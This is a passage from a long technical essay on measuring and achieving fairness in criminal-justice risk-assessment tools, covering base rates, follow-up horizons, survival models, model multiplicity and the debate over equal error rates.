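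Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used this kind of extrapolation in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They found that a machine learning model with no data on race recommended release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This gap accounted for 77% of the total racial difference in the model's recommendations. It combines both kinds of error because it compares white and Black defendants who would commit misconduct, and separately compares those who would not.

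*Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2025) used the same source of variation to build models that removed this discrimination and also predicted misconduct more accurately. The method needs many judges and nearly random assignment, which a small county may not have. Even with the missing outcomes filled in, follow-up still varies with case length, because pretrial misconduct means misconduct before the case closes.

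For some questions, released defendants are the right people to study. Moore, Ferguson and Guerin (2023), in *How accurate are rebuttable presumptions of pretrial dangerousness?*, asked what would happen if New Mexico detained more people. Anyone newly detained would be someone the courts would otherwise have released, and the records show what released defendants did.

### When violence is rare

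Moore and colleagues examined 15,134 felony defendants released in Bernalillo County. Among those with both the PSA's highest risk score and its violence flag, 7% had a new violent felony charge before their case closed, and 71% had no new charge of any kind. They call the 71% a false positive rate, but it corresponds to 1 − PPV.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, explains why such figures are to be expected. The argument uses the likelihood ratio (LR), (1 − FNR)/FPR, which ProPublica also cited in its reply to Northpointe. For a base rate *p*:

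PPV/(1 − PPV) = LR × *p*/(1 − *p*)

This is Bayes' theorem, and also Chouldechova's equation rearranged. It holds exactly for any flag, whether a formula or a judge produced it. Rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot help, because any cutoff still flags the same people.

Pollanen's data come from 4,743 people in ProPublica's COMPAS files, 17.3% of whom had a new violent arrest. COMPAS had a likelihood ratio of 4.3 for violence (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). Pollanen then calculated what the positive predictive value would be at the lower base rates typical of pretrial release.

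| Base rate | LR needed for a PPV of 50% | PPV if LR is 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (Broward County) | 4.8 | 47% |
| 5% | 19 | 18% |
| 3% | 32 | 12% |
| 2% | 49 | 8% |

The middle column follows from the theorem alone. The last column also depends on the assumption that a likelihood ratio from one Florida county would stay the same for a different tool, a narrower definition of violence and a shorter follow-up period.

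The PSA performed worse in the New Mexico studies than the projection assumed. In the two districts, 12.7% of people with the violence flag and 4.7% of the others had a new violent arrest or charge, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. In Bernalillo County the rates were 8.7% and 4.0%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. These rates include misdemeanors. Only 3.0% of the Bernalillo defendants had a new violent *felony* charge, so the PPV for that outcome is probably lower.

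Equal likelihood ratios produce unequal PPVs when base rates differ. In Bernalillo County, 5.3% of men and 3.4% of women had a new violent charge. If a flag had a likelihood ratio of 1.9 for both groups, 9.6% of flagged men and 6.3% of flagged women would have a new violent charge.

Heavier policing could lower a group's PPV even if its members were no more violent. Pollanen models a tool that counts marks on a person's record, such as past arrests, and supposes that nonviolent people in one group collect more of them. In an invented example with a 3% base rate in both groups, the PPV is 64% in the lightly policed group and 11% in the heavily policed one. The size of this gap depends on the numbers chosen and on the assumption that violent people in both groups have similar records. Heavier policing would probably change violent people's records too.

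The strongest objection to Pollanen's analysis is that its base rates come from released defendants, and detained ones may be more dangerous. A higher true base rate would raise the PPV, so the objection makes the analysis less conservative, although Pollanen says the reverse. A more convincing answer is that even if the base rate doubled from 3% to 6%, the required likelihood ratio would still be about 16, far above anything these tools achieve.

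Violence is rare in these data partly because the follow-up is short. Over two years, more of the same people would be arrested for a violent offense, so the PPV would be higher. But a higher PPV over two years would not justify detaining someone whose case will close in two months, because pretrial detention can only prevent violence that would have happened in those two months.

### Would a fixed window make groups comparable?

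An evaluator could count new arrests within a fixed period after release, such as 90 or 180 days, whether or not the case has closed. Groups J and K would then have identical error rates, as long as people kept behaving the same way after their cases ended.

A 90-day follow-up window often runs past the end of the case, after which defendants may not face the same chance of arrest. A defendant convicted on day 50 may spend the next 40 days in jail, where police cannot arrest him on the street. One whose case is dismissed goes free without supervision. If courts jail one group more often after conviction, that group will seem to have fewer arrests within 90 days. The median case in Bernalillo County lasted 50 days, so more than half of the cases there would have closed before a 90-day window ended.

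The evaluator could instead stop following people when their cases close and treat the remaining time as censored. This avoids counting arrests unrelated to pretrial release, but the usual corrections for censoring assume that people whose cases close early resemble those whose cases stay open. Pleas, dismissals and missed court dates make that assumption doubtful.

A shorter window would reduce both problems. About 81% of the Bernalillo defendants spent at least a month in the community before their case closed, so a 30-day comparison would cover most of them. But it would include very few violent arrests. Even over the whole pretrial period, only about 108 cases with Black defendants led to a new violent charge, so a false negative rate near 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

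A fixed window also leaves out the chance of arrest before the case closes, which a judge needs to know. In the example, that chance really is 27% for a member of group K, even if a slow court is part of the reason. The law may require this figure too. Sacramento County Probation (2022) explains in its study of the PSA that California defines validation of a pretrial tool in terms of new offenses before the court decides the current case. The same law requires counties to measure bias by gender, race or ethnicity, and they could supplement the required figures with a fixed-window comparison when they do.

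An equal number of days is the wrong standard for missed court dates, because a person can miss court only when there is a hearing. Severson and Ferguson note that Bernalillo's courts held more status hearings in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, which gave defendants more chances to miss one. Over the same 90 days, defendants in one group could have two hearings each while those in another have six. Dividing missed dates by scheduled hearings would make the groups easier to compare, and the evaluator could then count every hearing until the case closes.

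## Experiments with models trained to be fair over time

PATTERN and the Public Safety Assessment give each person fixed scores, and most teams in the Georgia contest built a new model for each year. A single time-to-event model can instead forecast a person's chance of rearrest by every horizon. Researchers have tried several ways to make such models fair, mostly with medical data. Each method equalizes a different quantity, seldom the false positive rate (FPR) at a chosen horizon.

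### One model for every horizon

A time-to-event model produces a survival curve, S(t | x), which gives the predicted chance that a person with characteristics x has no new arrest by time t. (S here means survival, not the score.) The predicted chance of rearrest by time t is 1 − S(t | x).

The most common version is the Cox model. Hu and Chen (2024), in *Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that it gives each person a single risk number f(x) and assumes that everyone's curve is a power of the same baseline curve S₀:

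S(t | x) = S₀(t)^exp(f(x))

For example, suppose the baseline curve is 80% at one year, 70% at two and 65% at three. A man with exp(f(x)) = 2 has twice the baseline rate of arrest, so the model squares those figures to get 64%, 49% and 42%. His predicted chances of rearrest are therefore 36%, 51% and 58%. The same curve gives interval forecasts. If he is not arrested in the first year, his chance of arrest in the second is 1 − 49/64, or 23%.

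Separate classifiers for each follow-up horizon could give the same man a 40% chance of rearrest within one year and 35% within two, which is impossible because the two-year period includes the first year. A time-to-event model avoids this contradiction because its survival curve never rises. It can also use data from a person whose record ends after 14 months, whereas a three-year classifier has to drop that person or estimate the outcome. An agency that later wants an 18-month forecast can read it off the same curve.

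In the Cox model, every survival curve is a power of the same baseline curve, so two people's curves never cross and the model ranks people in the same order at every horizon. It cannot predict that one woman is more likely than another to be arrested within the first year but less likely within three years. More flexible models can make such predictions. DeepHit, for example, is a neural network that estimates a separate probability of the event for each point on a time grid.

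### Equal average forecasts

One fairness criterion asks for the same average forecast in every group. The measure that Zhao and Ng use, described earlier, can be written for time t as:

D(t) = max over groups g of |average S(t | x) in g − average S(t | x) overall|

Their method keeps an accurate model as it is and mixes its forecasts with those of a simpler one.

1. Train an accurate model and freeze it. Zhao and Ng used a random survival forest, which averages the curves from 1,000 decision trees.
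2. Choose inputs for a simple Cox model, leaving out sex and race. Use the fewest characteristics that keep the model's group gap below a set tolerance.
3. Mix the two curves: S_mix(t | x) = α × S_accurate(t | x) + (1 − α) × S_simple(t | x), with α between 0 and 1.
4. Choose α and the simple model's coefficients to minimize the average over people of ∫(S_mix − S_accurate)² dt, plus λ∫D(t) dt.

The first term in step 4 penalizes departures from the accurate model, and the second penalizes group gaps. A larger λ puts more weight on fairness. Suppose the accurate model predicts an average chance of no arrest by two years of 55% in one group and 65% in another, while the simple model predicts 60% and 61%. With α at one-half, the mixture's averages are 57.5% and 63%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.5. A mixture of two survival curves is also a valid survival curve, whereas adding a correction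 to a curve could make it rise, which a survival curve cannot do.

Zhao and Ng tested this on 481 heart attack patients, where the event was death, and 1,129 employees, where the event was leaving the job. Both datasets were grouped by gender. The simple model used only length of hospital stay for the patients and a measure of extraversion for the employees. On the patient data, accuracy stayed fairly stable when the method trained the simple model and the weight together. Mixing two finished models reduced the gap further but lost more accuracy. On the employee data, several versions reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy over part of the range of λ. The patient result comes from a test set of about 96 people, and roughly half of their records ended before death.

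Zhao and Ng used COMPAS data only to make yes-or-no forecasts of recidivism. They list 7,214 people, the same number as in ProPublica's uncorrected two-year file. Several versions of their method substantially reduced the gap in predicted reoffending, but the gap in error rates changed less consistently because the method did not target it.

Hu and Chen criticize this kind of criterion because it ignores people's actual outcomes. Age strongly affects many health outcomes, so a good model should give older and younger patients different average forecasts. The same problem would arise for people released from federal prison, because men recidivate more often than women. Equal average forecasts would understate men's risk, overstate women's, or both.

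### Equal ranking accuracy

Other methods compare forecasts with outcomes by using the concordance index, the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly. Zhang and Weiss calculate it for each group and take the largest difference between groups:

1. Pair each person with everyone else, and discard pairs in which the records do not show who was arrested first.
2. Give the person's group one point if the model ranked the pair correctly and half a point if it gave both people the same risk.
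3. Divide each group's points by its number of usable pairs.
4. Subtract the lowest result from the highest. The difference is the "concordance imparity", or CI.

Zhang and Weiss then built this measure into a survival forest. An ordinary survival forest grows each tree by repeatedly splitting people into two branches, choosing the split that best separates early events from late ones. Their fair forest chooses the split with the highest value of log(SD) − log(CI), where SD is the log-rank statistic comparing the branches. It therefore gives up some separation for a smaller ranking gap. A split with no gap has an infinite value, so the forest chooses it even if it separates people poorly.

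The experiments tested the forest on two recidivism datasets. One covers 10,325 people from the COMPAS records, and the other, known as Rossi, covers 432 people released from Maryland prisons and followed for one year. The table also includes earlier researchers' Cox-type model, which penalizes group differences in average forecasts.

| | COMPAS, racial gap in points | COMPAS, overall concordance | Rossi, racial gap in points | Rossi, overall concordance |
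|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 22.4 | 69.2% | 11.4 | 64.2% |
| Cox-type model with group penalty | 11.8 | 72.2% | 9.3 | 59.3% |
| Ordinary survival forest | 25.3 | 72.6% | 16.5 | 65.6% |
| Fair survival forest | 9.6 | 76.2% | 8.9 | 69.0% |

The fair forest had the smallest gap and the highest concordance on both data sets. On the COMPAS data, it raised concordance for Black defendants to 68.9%, from 54.8% with the ordinary forest. Concordance for other defendants was slightly lower with the fair forest, at 78.5% compared with 80.1%.

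A fairness constraint usually reduces accuracy, so this gain needs an explanation. The ordinary forest may have been a weak baseline. Its 54.8% for Black defendants is barely better than guessing, while in ProPublica's tables the average of the true positive and true negative rates for COMPAS's own flag is 64% for both Black and white defendants. The improvement also looks smaller on a measure of how well the model separates people with and without an arrest by a given time. On that measure, the racial gap fell only from 14.8 points to 9.7.

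The Rossi results are much less certain. Only about 114 of the 432 people had a new arrest, so each concordance figure has a margin of error of roughly six points. The 3.5-point difference between the two forests could easily be due to chance. The data also cover only one year of follow-up, so they cannot show whether a model that is fair at one year is still fair at three.

The other two data sets were unrelated to crime. Among 8,873 hospital patients, the fair forest reduced the gap between men and women from 20.1 points to 9.2. Among 2.8 million customers of a subscription service, it reduced the gap from 21.1 points to 14.4. Overall concordance rose by one point for the patients and barely changed for the customers.

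### Who ranks above whom

A model can rank people equally well within each group and still place one whole group too low. The separate concordance values that Wang and colleagues proposed reporting for each pairing of groups can detect this. They call each value a group-conditional concordance index, or xCI:

xCI(a, b) = P(model gives i the higher risk | i has the event before j, i is in group a, j is in group b)

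Comparing xCI(a, b) with xCI(b, a) shows whether the model favors one direction. All of their tests used medical data.

| Model and outcome | First group | Correct if first group's member has the event first | Correct if second group's member does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model, stroke | Black, compared with white | 83.5% | 62.2% |
| Cox model, death | Men, compared with women | 80.5% | 42.6% |
| Same model without sex as an input | Men, compared with women | 64.1% | 62.8% |
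| PREVENT, cardiovascular disease | Men, compared with women | 81.5% | 75.5% |

The stroke model correctly ranked 72% of pairs of Black people and 75% of pairs of white people. An evaluator who checked only those figures would miss the 21-point difference between the two directions. Wang and colleagues checked PREVENT, an existing set of risk equations, on about 20,000 patients.

Checks within groups miss the problem because adding a positive constant to every score in group a does not change the order within the group. In mixed pairs, however, the constant moves more members of a above members of b, which raises xCI(a, b) and lowers xCI(b, a). At a fixed cutoff, it can only raise group a's FPR or leave it unchanged.

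Removing sex from the model that predicts death nearly eliminated the gap between men and women among 7,874 Minnesota residents. But when Wang and colleagues altered two blood measurements for every woman so that they revealed her sex, the model without sex had a gap of 31 points. A recidivism model without race could have the same problem if criminal history or neighborhood is closely correlated with race.

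The measure can account for records that end early by weighting pairs. If 80% of group a and 50% of group b are still under observation at month 12, a usable mixed pair with an event in that month has a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5), or 2.5. The weights become unstable late in follow-up, so the calculation stops at a chosen date, and the result still depends partly on that horizon.

Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model to minimize the difference between the two directions. They warn that a model might then reach equality by getting worse at the comparisons it handles well. Developers could instead maximize the lowest of the values, but this might give up a large overall improvement to avoid a small drop in the lowest value.

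Ranking measures can also reveal that a group is underrepresented in the data. In a separate experiment, Sonabend and colleagues removed a growing share of the disadvantaged group's members, and the gap in concordance grew again. The measure D-calibration did not reliably detect either the scrambling or the removals.

### The worst-case group

The methods above usually require a developer to name the groups, but Hu and Chen's method requires only a minimum group size, such as 10% of the population. It is designed to keep the average error low in every possible group at least that large, including combinations such as young Black women, without using race or sex in the training objective.

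In a sample of 1,000 people, the worst possible group under a 10% threshold is the 100 people with the largest prediction errors, so training concentrates on the people the model currently predicts worst. The guarantee does not cover groups smaller than the threshold. For example, Native Americans made up less than 5% of the women in PATTERN's validation study.

This approach, known as distributionally robust optimization, normally requires each person's error to depend only on that person. The usual Cox training loss does not meet this requirement, because it compares each arrested person's score with the scores of everyone still being followed and not yet arrested when that arrest occurred. Hu and Chen solve this by splitting the training sample. They also derive an exact version for the Cox model that needs no splitting.

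The experiments tested the method on three data sets, the largest of which had about 28,000 records from SEER, a US cancer registry. The method often scored better on fairness than methods that add a fairness penalty, including some that use demographic information in training. Its accuracy was lower than with ordinary training, though often not by much.

In the usual Cox loss, a person with no recorded arrest contributes no error of their own. The largest errors tend to come from people arrested despite low scores, so a model that concentrates on these errors would probably do more to reduce missed arrests than false positives. An agency mainly worried about wrongly flagging people would need a different loss.

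### Similar people, similar forecasts

Fairness can also concern individuals rather than groups. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's forecast with an average of the forecasts for similar people, giving more weight to those who are more similar. During training, they penalize the squared difference between the two. For models that predict a curve, they sum this squared difference over the whole follow-up period.

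Their three time-to-event data sets included Rossi, and the other two were medical. Stronger penalties generally reduced inconsistent forecasts, but the results depended heavily on the data set, especially for Rossi and for the heart attack patients. (The paper gives Rossi's censoring rate as 26.4%, but this seems to be the share arrested, since Zhang and Weiss report that 73.6% of the records were censored.)

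On COMPAS data, again with yes-or-no forecasts, a stronger penalty raised the average agreement between each person's prediction and those of similar people from 88% to 99%. Agreement alone is a weak test, because a model that made the same prediction for everyone would score 100%. The method also depends on who counts as similar. If two men differ only in their number of past arrests, and police arrested one more often because of where he lives, the method may treat them as different and leave the disparity in place.

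### Equal averages and rankings, unequal error rates

None of these criteria guarantees equal error rates at a cutoff. In the invented example below, groups L and M have five people each, with the same arrest dates. The agency flags anyone whose predicted chance of rearrest within two years is at least 50%.

| Outcome within two years | Forecast in group L | Forecast in group M |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested in month 3 | 70% | 70% |
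| Arrested in month 9 | 65% | 65% |
| No arrest | 55% | 25% |
| No arrest | 5% | 20% |
| No arrest | 5% | 20% |

The average forecast is 40% in both groups, which is also the actual share arrested. If everyone's one-year forecast is, say, 60% of their two-year forecast, the averages match at one year too. The ranking is perfect within and between groups, because everyone arrested earlier has a higher forecast than anyone arrested later or never. But the model wrongly flags one of the three people in group L who were not arrested and none in group M, so the FPR is 33% in L and 0% in M.

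The average forecast can stay the same while individual forecasts move across the cutoff, and a ranking does not depend on the cutoff, so a developer who wants to equalize error rates has to target them directly.

*Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk* (2018) describes an attempt to train a fair risk model in medicine. An existing model had overestimated ten-year risk for women and for Chinese patients, and underestimated it for Korean women. The researchers trained a new model on electronic health records, with equalized odds built into the training. They found that equalized odds was feasible but involved trade-offs that doctors and society would have to weigh.

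The same idea could extend to several horizons in recidivism. A developer could add this penalty to the usual training loss:

λ × Σ over t = 1, 2, 3 years of (|FPR_A(t) − FPR_B(t)| + |FNR_A(t) − FNR_B(t)|)

Each rate would need the censoring weights described earlier. The developer would also have to replace the yes-or-no flag with a smooth approximation during training, because a tiny change in a forecast usually changes no flags and so gives the training algorithm no direction for improvement.

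A time-to-event model has the advantage of letting the agency set a different cutoff for each horizon. For one purpose, it could flag people with at least a 30% chance of rearrest within one year, and for another, people with at least a 50% chance within three years. The earlier proof, that equalized odds at every horizon requires equal rates of rearrest throughout, applies only to a single, unchanging flag. With a different flag for each horizon, the developer can try to equalize error rates at each one. But a release decision is made only once, so it may still depend on a single flag.

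Training a model to be fair over time still conflicts with other kinds of fairness. According to the review *A Decade of Artificial Intelligence in Stroke Care (2015–2025)*, Engelhard and colleagues found that constraining stroke models to treat groups equally narrowed the gap between groups in how well the models ranked patients, but made the predicted risks less accurate within groups. A recidivism model could have a similar problem, especially if an agency uses the probabilities themselves and not just the ranking.

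### Separating the causes of a gap

A causal analysis can help to explain why two groups' arrest rates differ and how the reasons change over time. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, by Drago Plečko, divides the difference between two survival curves into three parts at each time t:

- **Direct:** the effect of group membership that does not pass through the measured intermediate factors.
- **Indirect:** the effect through factors that group membership may influence, such as the severity of a patient's illness.
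- **Spurious:** the part due to background differences that group membership does not cause but that go along with it. In Plečko's analysis these include age and socioeconomic status.

The method first estimates each person's survival curve from all the measured characteristics. It then switches the direct, indirect and spurious effects from one group to the other in turn. In a hypothetical recidivism example, 70% of white parolees and 60% of Black parolees have no arrest within two years. The estimate for white parolees falls to 67% when the direct effect changes, to 62% when their criminal records also change, and to 60% when their age and background change too. The 10-point gap then consists of 3 direct points, 5 indirect and 2 spurious. Repeating the calculation at one and three years would show which part was growing.

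The division depends on strong assumptions. The basic version assumes that, among people with the same measured characteristics, when a person's follow-up ends is unrelated to when the event occurs. Returns to custody could violate this assumption. It also assumes that no important unmeasured factor affects, for example, both a person's criminal record and the time to rearrest, but unrecorded differences in policing could do so. Plečko also develops versions for competing events and for follow-up that ends for reasons related to the outcome.

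Plečko applied the method to racial differences in deaths after admission to intensive care, not to recidivism. The method explains differences in outcomes rather than in a tool's mistakes. The example's figures, if real, would help explain why Black and white parolees had different base rates at two years, but an evaluator would still need the tool's flags to calculate either group's FPR.

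## Choosing a horizon, a cutoff and a model

An agency that wants a new risk tool can usually choose among several models, cutoffs and follow-up periods. The gap in false positive rates (FPR) between groups can shrink, grow or reverse as the follow-up period lengthens, so an agency that looks at all the results first can find a justification for almost any tool. It should make some of these choices before it sees any results.

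### An evaluation step by step

1. Write down the decision and how long it lasts. If a flag leads to a year of close supervision, the main horizon is one year. If a parole board is considering a man with three years left to serve, the main horizon is three years, because his release creates a risk to the public during those years.
2. Choose the outcome, the main horizon and the cutoff, and publish them before anyone calculates an error rate.
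3. Report FPR(*t*), FNR(*t*), PPV(*t*) and the rearrest rate at each score, with counts and 95% intervals. Do this for men and women, for each racial group and for each combination of sex and race. Correct for records that end early.
4. Repeat the calculations at neighboring horizons, such as 9 and 15 months for a one-year decision.
5. Adjust for the number of comparisons.
6. Compare the models at the main horizon, and publish the results for the other horizons too.

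Choosing the horizon is sometimes difficult. A federal prisoner who earns the extra credits tied to PATTERN for three years could leave prison about six months sooner. The extra risk to the public therefore lasts about six months, but the official error rates cover three years. An evaluator could report error rates for both periods, with wider margins of error for the shorter one.

The cutoff can be based on costs and benefits. Detaining a person with risk *r* prevents *r* crimes on average, so *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommends detention only when *r* is at least the cost of detention divided by the benefit of preventing a crime. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, the cutoff is 50%. An agency with 200 places in a program could instead flag the 200 people with the highest scores. A probability cutoff also needs a horizon, since a 30% chance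 of rearrest within one year is a much higher risk than a 30% chance within three.

The agency should fix the cutoff early because a model that treats groups equally at one cutoff can easily stop doing so at another, as *Towards Threshold Invariant Fair Classification* (2020) points out. In the Georgia contest, the racial gap in one model's false positive rates was 13 points at a 30% cutoff and less than two at 50%.

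Evaluators need to check combinations of sex and race because opposite gaps can cancel out. Suppose the FPR is 40% for Black men and white women, and 20% for white men and Black women. If the four groups have equal numbers of people without a new arrest, the FPR is 30% for each sex and 30% for each race.

Three racial groups and two sexes make six combinations and 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on FPR, FNR and PPV at three horizons takes 135 tests. If the groups did not differ, about seven of those tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by 135 and counts a result only if its p-value is below 0.0004. This is stricter than necessary because the tests at different horizons use mostly the same people. The evaluator could instead name one comparison in advance as the main test and apply the correction to the rest.

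A gap that fails such a test may still be large, so the agency should also decide in advance how large a gap it will tolerate, such as five points, and check whether the whole 95% interval lies within that limit.

### Two models and two decisions

In an invented example, an agency tests models X and Y on the same 4,000 people, 2,000 each from groups V and W. In each group, police arrest 500 people within one year and 1,000 within three years.

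| | X, group V | X, group W | Y, group V | Y, group W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, one year | 30% | 32% | 28% | 34% |
| FPR, three years | 20% | 29% | 23% | 26% |
| FNR, one year | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| FNR, three years | 40% | 46% | 46% | 40% |

Model X's FPR gap grows from two points at one year to nine points at three years, while model Y's shrinks from six points to three. Both models flag 1,630 people and make the same total number of each kind of error at each horizon, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

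If the decision is about a year of supervision, the agency should prefer X. If it is about releasing people three years early, the agency has a reason to prefer Y. Averaging the gaps at the two horizons would give 5.5 points for X and 4.5 for Y, and would lead the agency to choose Y, the wrong model for supervision. If the gaps change steadily between the two horizons, they are equal at about 22 months. For a two-year decision, the models would be so close that the agency could reasonably choose between them on cost or simplicity.

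Chance could account for some of this. Each one-year gap has a margin of error of about 3.3 points, so X's interval runs from about −1 to just above a five-point limit. The four-point difference between the two models is more certain because both scored the same people. If the models classify 9% of the people without a new arrest differently, the margin of error on that difference is about two points.

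Model Y also has a drawback. At three years, both models have a six-point gap in false negative rates, but X misses a larger share of future arrests in group W, while Y misses a larger share in group V. An agency that chooses Y for its smaller gap in false positive rates should state that reason, because choosing a main horizon does not determine which kind of error matters more.

### Catalonia's 78 similar models

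Researchers call the existence of many equally accurate models "model multiplicity". Singh and Castillo studied it in data on 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons between 2010 and 2019. They built scoring systems that add up whole-number points. Starting from accurate models, they searched for others with nearly the same accuracy and the smallest gaps in error rates by age, sex and nationality. This produced 78 models, each with an error on the training data within one percentage point of its starting model's.

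The models were tested on 1,881 people released in 2019. The outcome was return to prison on a new sentence within five years, the only horizon in the study. Balanced accuracy is the average of 1 − FPR and 1 − FNR.

| | FPR | FNR | Balanced accuracy | Largest FPR gap | Largest FNR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current RisCanvi formula | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| Boosted decision trees | 46.6% | 12.1% | 70.7% | 11.4 points | 5.4 points |
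| Points system chosen for accuracy | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Lowest risk among the 78 models | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |

The decision trees and the points system in the third row were almost equally accurate, but the largest FPR gap was 11.4 points for the trees and 2.5 points for the points system. This suggests that an agency could reduce the gap with little loss of accuracy.

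However, the gaps changed between data sets. On the training data, the points system had the larger FPR gap, 30.1 points compared with 17.8 for the trees. A developer who used those figures to choose the fairer model would have picked the wrong one for 2019. The test group was also small. If women made up the same share of it as of all releases, it included only about 70 women, and their FPR alone would have a margin of error of more than ten points. The 0.5-point gap in the last row is probably partly due to chance.

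The study also found that two of the 78 models, picked at random, gave the same person the same classification 91% of the time. In the worst case, with each model wrong about 30% of people and the errors spread as evenly as possible, two models would agree only about 57% of the time. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people. For the other 30% or so, the classification depended on which of these models the agency used.

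Singh and Castillo propose resolving such cases in the prisoner's favor by using the lowest risk that any of the models gives. This policy flags a person only if all 78 models do. Singh and Castillo base it on the legal principle of deciding doubtful cases for the defendant, and acknowledge that the policy misses more people who reoffend. Compared with the points system chosen for accuracy, it lowered the FPR by about 15 percentage points and raised the FNR by about 14. Raising the cutoff of a single model could have a similar effect, so part of the benefit may come from flagging fewer people.

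The training data also made the models overestimate risk. Five years had not yet passed for people released from 2015 to 2018, so Singh and Castillo included those who had already returned to prison and left out those who had not. About 55% of the people in the training data were recidivists, compared with 29% in the test data. Singh and Castillo say this helps explain why choosing the lowest risk worked well. They consider the problem unavoidable when building a model, and found that dropping those years made the predictions worse. A time-to-event model could have used the incomplete records.

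### The accuracy cost of fairness

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated how much crime a fairness requirement might cause. Using data on 3,377 Broward County defendants, they trained a model that excluded race to predict a violent arrest within two years. They then compared ways of detaining 30% of the defendants.

With one cutoff for everyone, the court would detain 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants who had no new violent arrest. Equalizing those two rates would increase violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7%. About 14% of the people then detained would be low-risk defendants whom the court would have released under the single cutoff. Requiring equal overall detention rates instead would increase violent crime by 9%.

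These estimates count violent arrests as violent crimes, and treat all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also used the same uneven follow-up rule that inflated ProPublica's base rates, so their risk estimates are probably too high.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* disputes that such a cost exists. It argues that a less discriminatory model with equal accuracy is almost always available, and that losing accuracy in predicting arrests is no real loss when the arrests are biased. The article tests models trained to have either equal flag rates or equalized odds, again with two-year outcomes. Its counts for 1,244 defendants give the following error rates when a high-risk prediction counts as a flag.

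| | FPR, Black | FPR, others | FNR, Black | FNR, others | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, ordinary model | 17.5% | 6.1% | 40.8% | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| Trained for equal flag rates | 0.6% | 0.2% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 65.9% |
| Second test, ordinary model | 26.7% | 10.1% | 23.7% | 49.7% | 76.5% |
| Trained for equalized odds | 7.5% | 2.7% | 50.8% | 71.5% | 75.9% |

The model with equal flag rates flagged only 23 of the 1,244 defendants, which made it almost useless. The capped forecasts in the Georgia contest achieved equality in the same way. Flagging nobody would have been correct for 64.5% of the defendants.

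The equalized-odds model is more promising. It reduced the racial FPR gap from about 17 points to five and made only slightly fewer correct predictions. But it flagged about half as many people as the ordinary model and missed 261 of the 441 people later arrested, up from 151. The FNR gap was still 21 points, so the model was far from satisfying equalized odds. A better comparison would raise the ordinary model's cutoff until both models flagged the same number of people.

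The article also reports larger accuracy losses, including 31% for Black defendants under equal flag rates. In these figures, accuracy means how well a model reproduces COMPAS's own high or low ratings, because the main data set does not record who was arrested again.

The article's argument about biased arrests is stronger for drug offenses than for violent ones, where the police records from 16 states are evidence against it. An agency that predicts violent arrests cannot assume that every loss of accuracy merely corrects for overpolicing.

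The conflicting findings on whether fairness requires a tradeoff can be reconciled because the studies changed different things. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept one set of risk estimates and moved the cutoffs, which must reduce safety if the estimates are right, while Singh and Castillo changed the model. Real risk estimates are never exactly right, so several models can fit the data equally well and still make different errors. None of these studies tested whether models that perform equally well at one horizon also do so at another.

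### Should error rates be equal?

The argument for equal FPRs concerns people who will not reoffend. Suppose a tool would flag 45% of these people in one group and 23% in another. If a flag means detention, those in the first group are about twice as likely to be wrongly detained. This is a comparative complaint, in the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, because it concerns how one group fares relative to another. People in both groups could also have a non-comparative complaint, that a court should not detain anyone on such weak evidence. Wrongly detaining more people from the second group would equalize the rates but answer only the first complaint.

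Critics reply that FPRs can differ even when a predictor is as good as possible. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues this with an example in which people have coins. In a simple version, there are two rooms of 20 people, each with a coin. In the first room, ten coins land heads 80% of the time and ten land heads 20% of the time. In the second, the figures are 60% and 40%. A forecaster who knows every coin's chances predicts heads for the ten coins in each room that are more likely to land heads. On average, ten coins in each room land tails, including two in the first room and four in the second for which the forecaster predicted heads. The FPRs are therefore 20% and 40%, yet the forecaster does not seem to have been unfair to anyone.

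A longer horizon makes this argument stronger. If everyone tosses twice and one heads is enough to count, the FPR falls to about 6% in the first room and 31% in the second. The gap grows from 20 points to 25, although the forecaster's knowledge and predictions have not changed.

According to the summary, a reply to Hedden concludes that his argument does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that equal error rates might even be necessary for fairness in some of them. Parolees differ from coins in that nobody knows their exact chances of reoffending. A tool's estimate of 60% is an average for people with similar records, and another reasonable model might estimate 45% for the same person. The Catalan study found that such differences could change the classification of about three people in ten.

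Calibration, which many critics of equal FPRs prefer, including many criminologists, can hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this with an invented court that detains anyone whose risk is at least 30%. Black and white defendants both have an average risk of 20%. The court uses prior arrests to divide Black defendants into groups with risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' prior arrests and gives them all a score of 20%. Every score is calibrated, yet the court detains only Black defendants. To detect this, an evaluator has to check what information the tool ignores.

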